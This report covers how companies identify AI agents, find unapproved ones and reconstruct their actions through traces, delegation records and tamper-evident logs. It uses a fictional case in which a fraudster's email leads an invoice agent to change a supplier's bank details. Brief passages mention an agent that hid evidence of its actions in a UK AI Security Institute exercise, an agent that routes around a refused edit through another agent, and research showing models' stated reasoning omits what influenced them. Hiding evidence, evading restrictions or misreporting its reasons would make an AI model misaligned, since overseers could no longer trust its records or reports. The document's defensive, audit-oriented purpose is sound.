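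In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, whose standards let people log in to many sites with one account, published a white paper called *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The think tank Foundation for American Innovation calls it a comprehensive survey of the challenges, including the need to narrow permissions along a delegation chain. OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that the identity systems companies have put in place don't give the fine-grained answers that people and agents expect.

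No single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026, according to Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity?* (2026). A company can manage its own agents without one, because it controls its login system and can require its software to record both the agent's name and the employee's. Okta has sold a product for managing agents' identities since April. A common standard matters more when Maya's agent deals with a supplier's agent, because neither company can dictate how the other records its agents' identities.

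### Three ways to lose the person behind an agent

Even if a company knows which agent caused a problem, it may not be able to find out who authorised the agent to act. Reid and colleagues identify three ways this can happen within a single organisation:

- Shared credentials. The agent uses an account that several people or departments share, or that isn't linked to anyone. If the agent that updates supplier records works through an account called "finance-automation", the log will contain that name whoever made the request.
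- An agent that serves several people. The agent has its own account, but the company doesn't record whom it was working for on each task. It might take requests from purchasing, accounts and the warehouse on the same morning, and the log would show only that the agent was busy.
- Unlinked identity systems. The agent has an identifier, but the company's systems don't properly connect it to an accountable person. This could happen if one department keeps a list of its agents and the main staff directory has no record of them.

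The three failures need different fixes. Separate credentials solve the problem of a shared account. When an agent serves several people, the system needs to record the person behind each task, which the "sub" entry in a token can supply. When systems are unlinked, somebody has to connect their lists and keep them up to date as staff come and go. Reid and colleagues say mature standards already provide the technology for all three fixes, which suggests that the main obstacle is the work of installing and maintaining it.

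Maya's invoice agent doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. The log entry names Maya, so it identifies an accountable person, but it doesn't show that an agent was involved. A company that checked only whether every log entry could be traced to an employee would count this one as a success.

### How many companies can trace an agent's actions?

The survey figure most relevant to Dante's pitch is that only 28% of organisations can trace what their agents do back to a human sponsor across all their environments, according to Strata Identity (2026), a company that sells identity software. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), the industry group that carried out the survey for Strata, instead wrote in its announcement that 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to "a human or system".

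A shared account is also a system, so a company that traced the change of bank details to "finance-automation" could answer yes to the broader wording and still not know which person to contact. The share of companies that can always identify a person may therefore be lower than 28%.

The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025, so the 28% represents about 80 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, but online surveys like this are rarely random. Strata paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire, though the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Respondents were judging their own organisations, so a confident answer doesn't prove that the tracing works.

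"Across all environments" is also a demanding condition. A company that could trace agents in its accounting system and email, but not in one old warehouse program, would have to say no. Some companies outside the 28% may therefore be able to trace agents in some of their systems. The survey is also more than a year older than Dante's launch, and both agents and the tools for managing them are changing quickly.

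Other answers in the same survey help explain the low figure. Among respondents, 44% said they used or planned to use fixed API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords. These methods are the most likely to record an agent's actions under an employee's name or under no name at all. A separate survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found that 68% couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit, which also sells access controls for software, commissioned that survey. Together, the surveys make it likely that the problem is common, but companies that sell a remedy paid for both.

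### Would separate identities make Dante unnecessary?

If the confusion comes from agents using employees' credentials, a company could give agents their own identities instead of buying Dante's software. This is a fairly strong objection, because separate identities with narrow permissions can prevent a bad change, whereas Dante may only help to explain it. NIST says that existing methods for delegating access can already handle many uses of agents. A company with a few approved agents and modern accounting software should probably set up these identities first, and may then be able to use its ordinary logs to work out who did what in most cases.

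But an identity doesn't show what the agent was told. Suppose the furniture company's log correctly recorded that invoice-agent-17, acting for Maya, had changed the timber supplier's bank details. The entry would be the same whether or not Maya had asked for the change. Even the fuller records that the Cloud Security Alliance recommends, which add the agent's authorisation at the time and the policies it ran under, don't have to include the words of Maya's request or the email. To recover those, the company needs records from the agent itself or the software around it, which is the job Dante describes as tracing.

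Unapproved agents are a different problem, because nobody has given them an identity. Maya's agent has no entry in the company's directory and no token with its name in the "act" field. Such agents seem common, since another Cloud Security Alliance survey found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. The company could reduce their number by making an administrator approve every new app that requests access. That would catch an agent that Maya connected by clicking "allow", but probably not one that worked in her open browser.

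NIST says consumers will keep sharing their passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy. Employees are likely to do the same. If Maya has to fill out a form and wait three weeks to get an official identity for an agent, she may well go back to lending it hers. Dante's software would then have the same problem as the accounting log, and would need other evidence to detect that a program was using her account.

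## How can a company find agents that nobody approved?

Maya's agent doesn't appear in the accounting log because it used her login, but it has probably left evidence elsewhere. If she clicked "allow", the login system has a record of the app. If she installed a program, there are files on her laptop. The agent probably sends text from her invoices to a model provider over the internet, and somebody may be paying a monthly subscription for it.

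Dante has not published which of these sources its software uses. Dina mentions agents that never got spending sign-off. This could mean that the software reads purchase records, or it could just be a description of the agents. Some other sellers are more specific. Okta, for example, lists its sources as the permissions employees have granted to apps, security software on laptops and other devices, browser plugins, and platforms for building agents, such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio.

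### Six places to look

| Where to look | What it can reveal | Access the company needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions granted to outside apps | Apps that employees let into their email, files or other accounts, and what each app may do | Administrator access to the login system or office software | Agents that use a password, an API key or an open browser session |
| Programs and settings files on laptops | Installed agents, the tools they connect to and sometimes past use | Security software with high privileges on every laptop | Personal devices, agents that run in the cloud, many home-made scripts |
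| Browser extensions | AI extensions, and activity on sites where employees build agents | Control of the company's browsers, often through a monitoring extension | Other browsers, and agents that work without one |
| Network traffic to model providers | Which devices connect to which providers | A monitoring point on the network, plus decryption to read the content | Laptops on other networks, models that run on the laptop itself, traffic through unfamiliar intermediaries |
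| Cloud and software audit logs | Agents built inside business software, new API keys, unusual bursts of activity | Administrator access to each service | Agents that act under an employee's name, and services with poor logs |
| Expense records | Subscriptions and usage bills from AI companies | Card statements, invoices and expense claims | Free tools, subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, agents bundled with approved software |

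The list of app permissions is a good place to start, because it already exists and an administrator can read it without installing anything. But an app's name may not show that it is an agent. A meeting planner that the company approved two years ago may since have gained a feature that answers email by itself. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) notes that agents sometimes arrive when somebody switches on a feature in software the company already has. In most of the six sources, the product may look the same as it did before.

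*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) gives the most detailed public account of how to search laptops for agents. It describes a free detector that Canale and Soulis built for Windows, which reads settings files, among other things. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and keep a list of those connections in a file at a known location. The file is evidence that somebody set up an agent on the laptop, even if the agent isn't running. The detector reads only files in the employee's own user folder, so it misses connections a programmer has set up inside a single project. It also can't inspect virtual machines, simulated computers that run inside the real one.

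Many office workers never install an agent, since they can build one on a website such as Zapier. A security product can retrieve a list of the company's agents from some of these sites, but others offer no way to get one. Help Net Security's *Nudge Security adds browser-based discovery for shadow AI agents* describes a product that detects agents through the browser instead. This probably suits Maya's case better than a search for programming tools, though employees may not like an extension that monitors their browsing.

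Network monitoring has become less useful as encryption has spread. The company may see that Maya's laptop contacted OpenAI, but not what it sent or which program sent it. If the connection goes through a content-delivery network, whose servers many unrelated sites share, the company may not even see the provider's name. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security firm WitnessAI tells agents from ordinary chats by looking for tool use in the content of the traffic. This works only if the content is readable.

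*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) showed that an eavesdropper could identify some agents from patterns in their encrypted traffic, without decrypting it. A company could use the same technique on its own network, but many requests produce traffic that looks generic. Canale and Soulis add that the technique gives only a probability and doesn't name the program or the user.

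Audit logs are better for finding agents that people built inside the company's business software. Some software makers also offer a list of agents, which saves searching the logs. For example, Microsoft's documentation gives a query that lists the agents registered with its Agent 365 product. A registry like this helps a company manage the agents it knows about, but is of little use for an agent that nobody registered.

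A company can search its expense records for AI purchases without new software, but it would miss employees who use free tools. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 70% of the employees who regularly used AI at work used free public tools. The company could also ask its staff, though in the same survey 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI.

### Why behaviour is not enough

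All of these searches work best for products already on a list. A programmer can write an agent in a few dozen lines of code, and it will have no product name or installer. It would be convenient to recognise such an agent by what it does, such as staying connected to an outside service and running commands on the laptop.

Canale and Soulis argue that a company can't identify agents by behaviour alone, because ordinary programs do the same things. Installing a software package, for example, also involves downloading files and running commands. They describe each running program by its behaviour, β, and its identity, ι, which includes the name of the service it connects to. Suppose an agent *a* has a "behavioural twin" *b*, the same script connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Then β(*a*) = β(*b*), so any detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*),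 and will either miss the agent or wrongly flag the twin.

Their own detector flags a program as a probable agent if it both connects to a known model service and starts a shell, a program that runs typed commands. They tested it on one computer with 12 agents made for the purpose, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, and ran everything five times. The detector found every agent in most of the runs and flagged none of the twins, while two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all of them.

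This is good evidence that knowing the service helps, but the test was too small to give an error rate for a real company, and the detector's own designers ran it. They also didn't test a more sophisticated behavioural detector, which might use the timing of a model's replies. An agent like Maya's, which reads email and edits accounting records, may never start a shell, in which case the company would need other evidence, such as a settings file, to find it.

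The detector can also miss agents because it scans only once an hour, and it can identify some providers only for one to five minutes after a connection, while Windows still has the looked-up name cached. An agent that worked on and off showed up in about one scan in three. If the scans were independent, eight of them in a working day would have a 1 − (2/3)⁸, or about 96%, chance of catching it at least once. But an agent that runs only once, for ten minutes, has about a one-in-six chance of being active during an hourly scan.

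### How many of the alerts are right?

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false alarms if agents use only a small share of accounts. Suppose a company much larger than Maya's has 10,000 accounts, and agents use 300 of them. Its detector catches 90% of those 300 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,700.

- Correct alerts: 0.90 × 300 = 270
- False alerts: 0.02 × 9,700 = 194
- Share of alerts that are right: 270 / (270 + 194) ≈ 58%

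The detector also misses 30 agents. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to check each alert, the false alerts alone take about 65 hours. They also take up employees' time if the company contacts each person whose account the detector flags.

The seller could truthfully advertise this detector as 98% accurate, because it classifies 9,776 of the 10,000 accounts correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would still be 97% accurate. A buyer should therefore ask what share of the product's alerts are right and what share of the agents it finds.

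The first of those shares depends heavily on how common agents are. If agents used only 30 of the 10,000 accounts, the same detector would give 27 correct alerts and about 199 false ones, so 12% of its alerts would be correct. With 300 agents and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, 93% would be correct. A company can lower its false alarm rate by requiring two kinds of evidence for each alert, such as a connection to a model provider and an unfamiliar app permission, but it will then miss agents that leave only one.

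### How many agents are still unseen?

A company can sometimes estimate how many agents it hasn't found by comparing two searches. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

Suppose a search of app permissions finds 120 agents and a search of laptops finds 100, with 60 agents on both lists. The first search therefore found 60 of the 100 agents on the second list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the agents in the company, the total is 120 / 0.6 = 200. The general formula is:

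estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second) / found by both = 120 × 100 / 60 = 200

The two lists contain 120 + 100 − 60 = 160 different agents, so an estimated 40 are unseen.

This works only if the searches are independent, meaning that an agent on one list is no more or less likely than any other agent to be on the other. In practice they probably aren't, because both searches are good at finding popular commercial products and bad at finding home-made scripts. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In the extreme case, suppose employees run another 50 agents on their own laptops, where neither search can find them. The company would still count 120, 100 and 60 and estimate 200 agents, when the true number was 250.

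The estimate can also be too high. App permissions mostly reveal agents that run on a vendor's servers, while a laptop search reveals programs on the laptop. If only 20 agents were on both lists, the formula would give 600, but the overlap might be small just because the two searches cover different kinds of agents. Poor matching also raises the estimate. Maya's agent could appear on one list as "InvoiceHelper" and on the other as an unnamed program on her laptop, and the company would count it as two agents.

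A more direct check is for the security team to set up 20 test agents and see how many the product finds. Five could be connected through the "allow" button and five could run in a browser, with the rest in scripts or inside approved software. If the product found all five that used the "allow" button and none of the five in a browser, the company would know to search browsers next. Dante's customers could run this test without knowing how the product works.

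### How common are unapproved agents?

The Cloud Security Alliance's figure of 82% comes from the most relevant survey of 2026. The Alliance surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

In the survey, 82% of respondents said their organisation had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that its security or IT staff hadn't known about, and about 41% said this had happened several times. This doesn't measure how many organisations have unknown agents now, because an agent is no longer unknown once the company has found it. Some of the workflows may also have been simple automation. But a company that never searched would probably have reported no discoveries, so the true share with unapproved agents could be higher than 82%.

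The survey also found that 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, and the Alliance considers much of this confidence misplaced. At least half of the respondents must have been both highly confident and among the 82% who had found unknown agents, since 68% and 82% add up to 150%. But a security team that has found unknown agents may have good reason to trust its search.

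Respondents most often reported finding these agents in internal automation or scripts (51%) and in AI platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%). Forty percent mentioned online business software with built-in automation, and the same share mentioned workflows that developers had created.

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* reports that 63% of practitioners lacked visibility into where their organisations use AI models and what those models expose, up from 56% in 2025 (Bromiley, 2026). The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, has less to gain from a high figure than a company selling discovery software. It surveyed 536 practitioners, with sponsorship from 14 companies, including Google and Microsoft (SANS Institute, 2026). The survey question covered AI in general, so the result supports the view that companies struggle to keep track of their AI use but doesn't show how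 many unapproved agents they have.

Figures for individual employees are less reliable. Microsoft says that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work, but that figure comes from a survey it commissioned of more than 1,700 data security professionals, who aren't typical employees and may not know what their colleagues use. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026*, which the software company AvePoint commissioned, 21.1% of organisations didn't know whether their staff were using unapproved agents.

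Canale and Soulis cite one measurement that doesn't rely on opinion. A security vendor examined the computing environments of nearly 10,000 developers and found that 50.8% had at least one MCP server, a program that gives agents access to a tool. The figure doesn't show how common unapproved agents are, because companies had presumably approved some of these servers and developers use such tools more than most people. The same vendor says that security teams see only about a third of the AI in their organisations, but it based this on customers of its own discovery product, which can't count AI it doesn't find.

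### Keeping the list up to date

A search gives a company a list that starts to go out of date the same day. Employees connect new agents, and agents can write scripts or install tools that nobody approved. Canale and Soulis describe the growth with a simple equation:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

Here *X*ₜ is the number of unapproved tools in month *t*, and δ is the share that the company retires or employees abandon each month. A fraction φ of the tools are agents, each of which creates σ new tools a month. Each of the *A*ₜ employees who use unapproved agents adds ρ tools a month. The number of tools grows exponentially if σφ is greater than δ and levels off otherwise.

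In one of Canale and Soulis's examples, each employee creates 0.5 tools a month and σφ is 0.10. If δ is 0.05, the number of tools per employee keeps growing, but if δ is 0.15, it settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10. These values are only illustrations, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, so exponential growth is only a possibility. The equation does show why finding agents isn't enough if the company leaves them running. Only 21% of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey had a formal process for retiring agents.

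If a company simply bans the agents it finds, its next search may be harder. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) warns that employees who can't do their work with approved tools will probably go around the company's controls. If Maya's colleagues see her get into trouble, they may run their own agents on personal laptops, which most of the six sources can't cover. Canale and Soulis's detector instead shows the employee a company policy notice that she must acknowledge, and lets the agent continue. That seems reasonable for an agent that summarises meetings, but the furniture company would want to immediately stop one that can change a supplier's bank details.

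## How can a company reconstruct what an agent was told and what it did?

Suppose the furniture company's search has found Maya's invoice agent and the supplier-records agent it called. The security team still doesn't know whether the change of bank details at 10:42 came from Maya's request, a fraudster's email or an agent's mistake. To find out, the team needs a trace that links Maya's request to the edit in the accounting system, including what the agents read and passed to each other.

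Few experts would dispute the need for such records. A report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. But it describes managing systems with several agents, like the pair in Maya's case, as still being researched.

### A trace of Maya's morning

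Engineers have long traced ordinary software, for example to find out which part of an online shop is slowing down the checkout. A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation, with its start and end times and details such as the program's name. All the spans in a trace share a trace ID. Each span also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span for the operation that started it.

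The open-source project OpenTelemetry publishes a common vocabulary for spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends it to agents, with "invoke_agent" for starting an agent, "chat" for a call to a language model and "execute_tool" for the use of a tool. A full trace of Maya's morning might look like this, leaving out the invoices that caused no trouble:

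| Span | Parent | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | invoke_agent, invoice agent | Maya's request to get the week's invoices ready for payment |
| 2 | 1 | chat | The model's output, a request to open a message |
| 3 | 1 | execute_tool, read email | The message about the new bank account |
| 4 | 1 | chat | The model's output, a request to hand over the update |
| 5 | 1 | invoke_agent, supplier-records agent | The instruction to update the timber supplier's record |
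| 6 | 5 | chat | The model's output, a request to edit the record |
| 7 | 5 | execute_tool, edit supplier | Supplier 2218, the new account number, and the result "success" |

The security team would start with span 7, the edit. Its parent is span 5, the handover, and the parent of span 5 is span 1, which contains Maya's request. The team now knows that the change came from her task and that she didn't explicitly ask for it.

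The fraudster's email is in span 3, which isn't on that path. Parent links show which operation started which, but not what information led to an action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an investigator has to infer what each step relied on. Here this is easy because the account number in the email matches the one in the edit. It would be much harder if the agent had read 40 messages and then written a summary with a mistake in it.

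### What an ordinary trace leaves out

Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions doesn't record the text that goes into and out of the model unless somebody switches this on, and OpenTelemetry warns that the text is likely to contain personal data. With the option off, the company could still have all seven spans and know which agent called which. But it might have neither Maya's request nor the email, so it might not know what the agents had been told.

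The vocabulary is also still changing. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. The operation names in Maya's trace come from the version before the move. Two products that follow different versions may use different names for the same thing, and someone then has to translate the names before combining the records.

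Somebody also has to make the agent's software produce spans. A November blog post by OpenTelemetry (2026) describes the work for each new agent framework, the ready-made code that developers build agents on. An engineer has to find the right places in the code, match each operation to the conventions, test the result, and keep it working as the framework changes. Nobody at the furniture company did this for the agent that Maya connected in ten minutes. The agent's vendor may have done it, but then the spans are probably on the vendor's servers.

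### Why matching by time fails

Without parent links, the security team would have to compare the times in different logs. This works if Maya's agent does one thing at a time. But suppose that she had also asked it to copy some updated supplier details from the purchasing department's spreadsheet into the accounting system, and that it worked on both tasks at once:

| Time | System | Event |
|---|---|---|
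| 10:40 | Email | The agent opens the timber supplier's message |
| 10:41 | Shared files | The agent opens purchasing's spreadsheet |
| 10:42 | Accounting | Maya's account changes the timber supplier's bank details |
| 10:43 | Accounting | Maya's account changes a varnish supplier's address |

The new bank details could have come from the spreadsheet, which would mean Maya asked for the change, or from the email, which would mean she didn't. The timing fits both explanations. A rule that linked each edit to the last thing the agent had opened would attribute the change to the spreadsheet and miss the fraud.

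Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove a general version of this in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. If the records of a set of events don't show which task each event belongs to, different ways of dividing the events between two tasks produce the same records, so nobody can work out from the records alone which division is right. The proof covers traces as well as time stamps, because one task can produce several traces and one trace can contain parts of several tasks. Investigators often have other clues, such as the matching account number, but the proof rules out a method that always works without them.

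Mishra and Sharad, who work for the log-analysis company Splunk and its owner Cisco, propose recording the task at the time. They call a grant of authority from a person to an agent a delegation, and give each delegation an ID. If an agent passes on part of the job, the new delegation gets its own ID and a link to its parent. Two of the events from Maya's morning might then look like this:

```
10:40  delegation=D1  parent=none  principal=maya
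       agent=invoice-agent           tool=email       action=read
10:42  delegation=D2  parent=D1    principal=maya
       agent=supplier-records-agent  tool=accounting  action=write
```

The spreadsheet task would have a different ID, say D3, so the team could immediately see that the change of bank details wasn't part of that task. A search for D1 and its descendants would list everything that followed from the invoice request, even if the two agents ran on different software and produced separate traces.

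The IDs come from a gateway, a program that sits between the agents and their tools and inspects each call. The gateway ties each ID to a person who has logged in, so an agent can't simply make one up. If the gateway can't match a call to a delegation, it marks the call as unknown.

A simpler method is to label everything in a conversation with the same ID. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires a conversation ID on every span so that it can group an agent's traces. Mishra and Sharad object that retries and calls to other agents can split one task into several sessions, and that one ID can't show which agent gave work to which. A conversation ID may well be enough for a company whose agents rarely call each other.

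### How much delegation IDs helped in tests

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and measured what share of a task's events each method could recover. Grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when agents often retried failed steps. The typical task broke into 35 disconnected pieces in the parallel case and 55 with retries.

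These are bad results for tracing, but Mishra and Sharad designed the simulation to strain the older methods. Only 60% to 80% of events had a trace ID. In a third workflow, where agents called other agents, grouping by trace recovered all the events of the typical task, because the simulation happened to give each task one connected trace.

Time windows did better on this measure, with a median of 100% in all three workflows, but the measure counts only missing events. A window wide enough to include events from several other tasks still scores 100%. Mishra and Sharad also counted how many different groupings would fit the records, but their text and table disagree about which method produced some of the worst counts, so those figures are of little use for comparing the older methods.

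Delegation IDs scored perfectly on every event that passed through the gateway. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that this follows from the design, since the gateway also supplied the correct answers. The test is therefore evidence of how the alternatives fail, but not of how well the IDs would work in a real company. The overhead measurements, from a small deployment with real tool calls, are more informative. The extra fields added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. A company with a million events a day would store only about 250 megabytes more each day.

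### Measuring how much a company can recover

A company can log every action its agents take and still record too little to reconstruct what happened. Nian and colleagues propose separate measures for whether an action appears in the records and whether the records are detailed enough to reconstruct it. The accounting log includes the change at 10:42, so it does well on the first measure. But suppose the company decides it needs six facts about such a change: the time, agent, supplier, field, old value and new value. The log line has only the time, supplier and field, so it scores 3 / 6 = 0.5 for detail.

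For responsibility, they propose two measures based on the chain behind each action. The chain starts with whatever carried out the action and goes back to the person who began the task. For the change of bank details, it has four members:

accounting tool ← supplier-records agent ← invoice agent ← Maya

*Attribution Completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the company can recover the full chain. *Attribution Chain Depth* is the average number of members it can recover from each chain. Suppose Maya's morning involved ten relevant actions, each with a chain of four members. The records contain the full chain for six actions but only the accounting tool for the other four.

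- Attribution Completeness: 6 / 10 = 0.6
- Attribution Chain Depth: (6 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 2.8

Depth counts only the unbroken stretch from the start of the chain. The accounting log lists the right person, Maya, but omits both agents between her and the tool. The recovered depth is therefore 1, as it would be if Maya were missing too. This measure is stricter than asking whether a company can trace an action to an employee.

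A company could get a good score and still lack the records that matter most. If nine of the ten actions only read invoices and the tenth changed the bank details, losing the chain for the tenth would leave completeness at 0.9. Average depth is even harder to interpret, because a company whose agents never call each other has short chains and a low average even when its records are perfect. Nian and colleagues use depth only as a diagnostic and don't say what score is good enough. A buyer could ask for separate completeness scores for payments, changes of bank details and other actions that are hard to undo.

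A full chain doesn't establish whether anyone broke a rule. Suppose the furniture company requires a second employee to confirm every change of bank details, but its records have no field for approvals. Nian and colleagues call compliance with this rule undecidable, meaning that the records can't show whether the company followed it. Recording more events won't help if the records still lack that field.

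The trace also needs to include failed attempts. The invoice agent may have tried to edit the record itself, been refused, and only then turned to the supplier-records agent. A trace of only the successful steps would make this way around a restriction look like a routine handover.

### Checking permissions along the chain

Records of the chain can also help establish whether an action was allowed. In *SARC* (short for state, action space, reward and constraints), Besanson (2026) proposes a design in which each entry lists the chain of people and agents, the agent that chose the action, the agent that carried it out, the tool, the permissions in force, and the rules the system checked.

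Under SARC, an agent may do only what everyone before it in the chain may do and what it may do itself. In mathematical terms, its permissions are the intersection of all the sets of permissions along the chain. Suppose Maya and the invoice agent may both read and edit supplier records, while the supplier-records agent, despite its name, has permission only to read them:

```
Maya                      {read, edit}
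invoice agent             {read, edit}
supplier-records agent    {read}
intersection              {read}
```

The edit at 10:42 breaks the rule. The accounting system allowed it because it checked only Maya's login, which the supplier-records agent was using. A system that calculated the intersection before each action could have blocked the edit. If it only recorded the permissions, the security team could still find the violation afterwards.

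If the invoice agent may only read and the supplier-records agent may edit, the intersection is still {read}. Permissions can shrink at each handover but not grow, so an agent with few permissions can't use a more powerful one as its confused deputy.

The intersection rule can be too strict. The company might want the invoice agent to have read-only access and to send all edits to a specialised agent that checks them carefully. The rule would forbid this unless the company made an exception or gave the invoice agent a permission that it should never use directly. The rule would also allow the fraudster's change if Maya and both agents had permission to edit. To stop that change, the company would still need a second employee's approval. Besanson's design also lets a company require the authority of several people for one action.

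The token exchange standard also doesn't let systems base access decisions on the earlier agents named in a token. To apply the intersection rule, a company would instead have to reduce the token's permissions at each handover.

Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task, in 50 runs of 1,000 orders each. Neither SARC nor a set of simple rules in the ordinary workflow let through any unapproved order above €50,000. The simulation's constraints covered order size, total spending and new suppliers, so the test provides little evidence about whether intersecting permissions would work in a company where agents call each other.

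### Detecting changes to the records

A trace is poor evidence if somebody could have rewritten it. Both the person who made a mistake and the agent may have access to the log. An agent in the UK AI Security Institute's July exercise hid evidence of what it had done in a similar way. A company should therefore keep its records where the agents can't change them.

It can also make changes detectable with a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, even a tiny change gives a different one, and with a good function nobody can practically find other data that produces the same result. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each event also depends on the one before it:

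h(*i*) = H(h(*i* − 1), event *i*)

With shortened, invented fingerprints, the log of Maya's morning might look like this:

| *i* | Event | h(*i*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maya asks for the invoices | 7c1e |
| 2 | The invoice agent reads the message | 03fa |
| 3 | The supplier-records agent edits the bank details | b95d |
| 4 | The invoice agent drafts a payment | 41a0 |

Suppose somebody later alters the account number in event 3. Anyone who recalculates that event's fingerprint will no longer get b95d. The culprit could replace b95d with the new value, but event 4's fingerprint is calculated using b95d, so 41a0 would then be wrong too. To hide the change, the culprit has to recalculate every fingerprint from event 3 onwards.

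A person with full control of the log can do that, or can delete the last few events and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The usual defence is to regularly send the latest fingerprint to a separate system, or to sign it with a key that the log's administrators can't use. Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels: none, a log that only accepts additions, a hash chain, and a signed record that outsiders can verify. Only two of the approaches to agent records that they surveyed offered any way to detect tampering. They also warn that signing an old log protects it only from that moment on, since somebody may have altered it earlier.

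A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If the supplier-records agent's edit had bypassed the logging software, the other three events would still form a valid chain. The chain also doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The company can find some missing events by comparing the agent log with the accounting system's own log. If a change of bank details appears only in the accounting log, either a person made it by hand or an agent's action went unrecorded.

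### When part of the trace is missing

Even a careful company will often have only part of a trace. If Maya's invoice agent runs on its vendor's servers, the vendor may have her request and the model's outputs, while the company has only the resulting calls to its email and accounting systems. The vendor may keep its records only briefly, be slow to share them, or never have stored them. A company can ask about this before it approves an agent, but it won't have that chance if an employee connects one without telling it.

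A gateway has a similar blind spot because it records only what passes through it. Mishra and Sharad suggest listing the tools that should be sending records and treating a lack of records from any of them as a warning. This could reveal that an approved agent has started to avoid the gateway. It would reveal much less about Maya's agent, which was never on the list and may have worked in her open browser.

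Where a gateway does cover an agent, keeping good records need not slow the agent noticeably. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks and records each tool call before it happens. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model often takes seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a selected set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The tests were small, and some of the researchers also built the tool. Even Aegis, which signs its records and links them in a hash chain, records which program carried out an action more reliably than everything that led to it.

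Nian and colleagues also describe a way to recover part of a trace from an agent's writing. Each agent's model uses certain words slightly more often, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. An investigator who has the keys can estimate which agent wrote which part of a document, even without logs. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' names and identifiers, it attributed only 22% to 24% correctly, although the comparison methods attributed no more than about 4%.

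The technique might help with a long report that several agents wrote together. It would do little for Maya's employer, because the company would have had to set it up in advance and because a copied account number leaves almost no choice of words in which to hide a pattern.

### Why an agent's explanation may be wrong

A full trace may include the model's explanation of its own actions. Before the handover, for example, the invoice agent's model might have written that the supplier had confirmed its new account and that the record was out of date. The security team might be tempted to copy this into its report as the reason for the change.

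A model's stated reasons can differ from what influenced its output. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions, some with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. These rates may not apply to current office agents, because newer models have replaced both and editing a supplier's record is different from answering a test question. The experiment still shows that an investigator can't assume a model's explanation is complete.

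The security team can test an explanation by rerunning the task in a copy of the system that can't make real payments. It could give the invoice agent the same request and mailbox, with and without the timber supplier's message, and run each version many times because a model's output varies. If the agent asked for new bank details in 18 of 20 runs with the message and in none without it, the message was almost certainly the cause, whatever reason the agent gave at the time. This test requires a record of the exact model and instructions, and the vendor must still offer that model.

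Delegation records have a related limit. Mishra and Sharad's system attributes the fraudulent change to Maya's invoice task, because the agents made it using the authority she gave them. That attribution is correct, and the company can use it to identify which task to stop, but it doesn't mean that Maya wanted the change. Mishra and Sharad say explicitly that their system doesn't infer what anyone intended.

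### Employees' privacy

The more detail a trace includes to explain an agent's actions, the more it reveals about the people it covers. Maya's agent searched her whole mailbox for invoices, so a complete record could include a message from her doctor, a colleague's explanation for taking sick leave, or a complaint about her manager. Some of these people never used an agent and only sent Maya an email. The record would also show how Maya words her requests and how much of her work the agent does.

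This is a serious objection to tools like Dante's, whose makers promise to establish what each agent was told. To do that, the software needs access to employees' instructions in some form. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with the European data protection principle that organisations should collect only the personal data they need. They suggest several ways to reduce the problem, but say they haven't established which would keep the records good enough for an investigation.

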